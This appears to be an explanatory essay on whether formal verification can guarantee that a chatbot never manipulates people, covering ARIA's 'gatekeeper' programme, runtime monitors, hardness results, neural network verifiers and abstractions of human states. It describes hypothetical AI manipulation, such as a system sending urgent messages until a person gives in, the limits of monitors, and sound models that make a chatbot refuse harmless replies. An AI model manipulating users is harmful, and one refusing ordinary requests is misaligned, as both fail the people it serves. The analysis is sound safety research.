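Critics doubt that safety can be proved over a world model that contains people. Formal verification works best on computer programs, whose rules engineers know exactly. In one project, testers attacked a manned helicopter that ran formally verified software, and the verified parts withstood the attacks, but the proofs did not cover the pilot's decisions. Nobody knows the equivalent rules for a person or can measure a person's starting state. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

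Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy for people to interpret. They propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check that the specification holds for every one. The model is then sound if the set always includes what the person actually does.

They also reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least

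(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is only 37% after 1,000 steps. Reaching 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. Developers would also have to know ε for the messages that the system would choose, not just for ordinary conversations.

They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weak for manipulation, because the model in the experiment with two squares was good enough to steer people but too inaccurate for a useful guarantee.

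Their most convincing reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A regulator can dispute a written assumption about how users respond to flattery much more easily than one implicit in training data.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup if events contradict the world model. In a conversation, however, the monitor would detect an unexpected response only after the message had affected the person, and a deceived person may reply normally.

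### The programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the programme's aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme director's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the plan changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Applications will start with cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

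Its long list of possible applications includes power grids, medical devices and clinical trials, but nothing that involves conversation or persuasion. Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check scientific models of epidemics, economies and similar systems for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of a chatbot's users could still be wrong about them.

The programme relies on AI agents to write most of the proofs. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects safety to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Faster theorem proving would therefore help with the verifier but would not provide the missing facts about people.

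### One prediction and all possible messages

Even a complete model of one user would predict the responses to only one message at a time, while the guarantee covers every message the system could send. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

possible messages of 1,000 words. Each message also changes the person, so the developers would have to check sequences of messages too.

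The weaker guarantee, which allows a small risk δ, might need far less work. Developers could simulate about 3/δ conversations between the finished chatbot and the complete model. If none contained manipulation, they could be 95% confident that the probability of manipulation in a conversation was below δ, however many messages were possible. But the result would apply only to that version of the chatbot, that user, and conversations that start in the same ways as the simulated ones.

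To cover all inputs without listing them, a verifier has to reason about large groups at once. Here is a tiny neural network whose two inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Each term is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This limit is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier can get a tighter limit by considering two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is 0 and y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is 0 and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so y never exceeds 1. Splitting a problem and finding a limit for each part is called branch and bound.

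### Why the worst case is so hard

Many neural networks consist largely of units that compute max(0, z), called ReLUs. Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check. Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every such network would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof uses ReLUs to encode logic puzzles. If a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then

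1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can add up thousands of such conditions, using 1 − a for "not a", and subtract a penalty for any input strictly between 0 and 1. Its output reaches the number of conditions only if some combination of true and false satisfies them all. A verifier that could quickly decide whether this happens could therefore decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

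Proving safety over a whole conversation can be harder still. Suppose a machine has n on-off switches, and short rules determine how each message changes them. Deciding whether some sequence of messages leads to a bad state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. One reason is that even the shortest route to the bad state can be extremely long. A machine that uses 60 switches as a counter takes about 10^18 steps to reach its last state. Each switch stores one bit, and the estimate for a neuron-level model of a human brain was at least 10^16 bits.

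There may be no method for proving that programs with unlimited memory are safe. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every AI agent that an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever break its safety rules. But he also identifies cases that developers can certify efficiently when the number of steps is limited.

These hardness results concern methods that must work on every machine, but a particular machine may have a very short proof. If the bad state requires switch 7 to be on, switch 7 starts off, and no message can turn it on, then the machine is safe whatever the other switches do. Ammann hopes that AI can search for "certificates", compact objects that prove a property and are hard to find but easy to check. Engineers can also design software to make such proofs easier, but they can't do the same with the people who use it.

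### What verifiers can do now

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a program that verified properties of neural networks in a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so splitting every ReLU into its active and inactive cases would produce about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The program avoided nearly all of them, and it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

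Progress since then has been considerable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). In a typical task, a program must either prove that no change up to a given size will alter the label a network gives one picture, or find a change that does. Each set of tasks can take at most six hours in total. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150 points.

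One set of tasks uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and Centaur has about 500 times as many. A proof about one picture also covers only the pictures close to it, but a guarantee against manipulation would have to cover every conversation.

Even in this competition, a proof can differ slightly from what a computer does. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases remain, because computers round numbers while many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. These disputes can arise even when the network is fully known, and a model of a person leaves much more room for error.

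### Three ways to simplify a person

Verifiers usually handle large systems by simplifying them. Suppose a person receives plain and urgent messages, and we want to rule out the state "gives in".

| State now | After a plain message | After an urgent message |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and curious | Calm and bored | Hurried |
| Calm and bored | Calm and bored | Hurried |
| Hurried | Calm and bored | Gives in |
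| Gives in | Gives in | Gives in |

An exact abstraction merges the two calm states. Both lead to a calm state after a plain message and to "hurried" after an urgent one, so the difference between curious and bored never affects whether the person gives in. In general, let g(s) be the simplified description of state s, and next(s, x) the state that follows after message x. The abstraction is exact if, whenever g(s) = g(s′),

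g(next(s, x)) = g(next(s′, x)) for every message x

and no group mixes states in which the person has given in with states in which they haven't. For systems that change at random, the corresponding condition is known as lumpability. Scale separation in the brain is a condition of this kind. Computer scientists call a similar relation between states bisimulation.

A sound but wide abstraction might merge all three states in which the person has not given in. It then has to allow two results after an urgent message, "not given in" and "gives in". Let F(g(s), x) be the set of results it allows. Soundness requires that

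g(next(s, x)) ∈ F(g(s), x) for every state s and message x

An abstraction can also be neither exact nor sound. Suppose the developers merge the same three states but record only the most common result. If most urgent messages reach calm people, the model will predict that an urgent message never makes anyone give in.

Here is what each model implies about three rules for the system, if the person starts calm:

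| Rule | Real person | Exact model | Sound but wide model | Most-common-result model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never send urgent messages | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Never send two urgent messages in a row | Safe | Safe | Can't tell | Safe |
| Send anything | Unsafe | Unsafe | Can't tell | Safe |

The last model is right about two of the three rules and might score well on ordinary data. But a system that relied on it could send urgent messages until the person gave in.

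A simple procedure finds the smallest exact abstraction. It starts with two groups, "gives in" and everything else, and splits any group whose members lead to different groups after the same message. Here, it separates the hurried state from the calm ones, because an urgent message makes only the hurried person give in, and then it stops. The procedure is fast for four states, but nobody could list all the states of a brain. If almost every memory can affect some later response, the procedure may also keep splitting groups until few states still share one.

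### Exact descriptions of complicated systems

Research on cellular automata gives some reason for hope. In the simplest kind, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns so complicated that the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed there is no shortcut to predicting them, meaning that finding the row after a million steps would take about as much work as running the million steps.

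Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for exact simplified versions. They replaced each block of N cells with one coarse cell, using a projection P, and looked for a new rule B such that

P(N steps of the old rule from row a) = one step of B from P(a)

for every starting row a. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including some that Wolfram had thought irreducible. They suspect that limited computing power explains the other 16.

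The cellular automaton rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and coloured a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Some small changes to the original row spread without limit but never alter the coarse row. A brain might similarly amplify an extra spike without changing anything relevant to manipulation.

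Rule 110 is a more demanding test. It can carry out any computation, so no method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. Yet some facts about it are easy to prove, such as that the pattern white-black-white-black-white can never appear after the first row. Five cells depend on seven cells one step earlier, and none of the 128 possible arrangements of those seven produces the pattern, so checking them proves the result for all later rows, whatever their length. Israeli and Goldenfeld used an impossible pattern of this kind to build an exact coarse version of rule 110.

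A manipulation guarantee also claims that something never happens. But this coarse version of rule 110 describes almost nothing else about the rule's behaviour. When Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to keep more information, they could simplify the rule much less, removing only 1,131 of the 4,096 possible states for blocks of 12 cells.

*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory may depend only on finding the right level of description. That is too optimistic for manipulation. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew the rules exactly and could accept any projection that worked, whereas a useful description of a person must distinguish someone who has been deceived from someone who has been informed. There is probably no small description that makes this distinction exactly for every message, because a remembered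 remark can change how someone takes another message years later.

Some bad outcomes may still be provably impossible. For example, a person can't reveal a password they have never had, whatever a chatbot tells them, and proving this takes almost no psychology.

### The price of soundness

Developers without an exact description can use a sound one instead, but it may block a lot of ordinary conversation. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 possible replies to a question, 10 of them manipulative, and its model sorts the replies into 20 groups of 50. The model doesn't distinguish between replies in the same group, so the chatbot has to avoid every group that contains a manipulative one. If the 10 manipulative replies are all in different groups, the chatbot loses 500 replies, 490 of them harmless. With 100 groups of 10, it would lose 100 replies, 90 of them harmless.

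Manipulators and friends both use urgency, praise and sympathy. "Your train leaves in ten minutes" is helpful if it's true and may be manipulative if it isn't. A sound model without access to the timetable may therefore forbid the warning.

The range must also cover every user. If 2% of users would take encouragement as permission to do something dangerous, and the model can't identify them, the chatbot has to withhold that encouragement from everyone. If the model could identify them, the chatbot could speak more freely to the other 98%, but misclassifying a single user could make the model unsound.

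A chatbot also needs a safe fallback for when no reply can be proved safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup. Falling silent is usually safe for a chatbot that sells train tickets, but it could harm someone who is talking to a chatbot while in distress.

Developers whose chatbot refuses too many harmless requests will want to narrow the ranges, which they can do safely only with better evidence about people.
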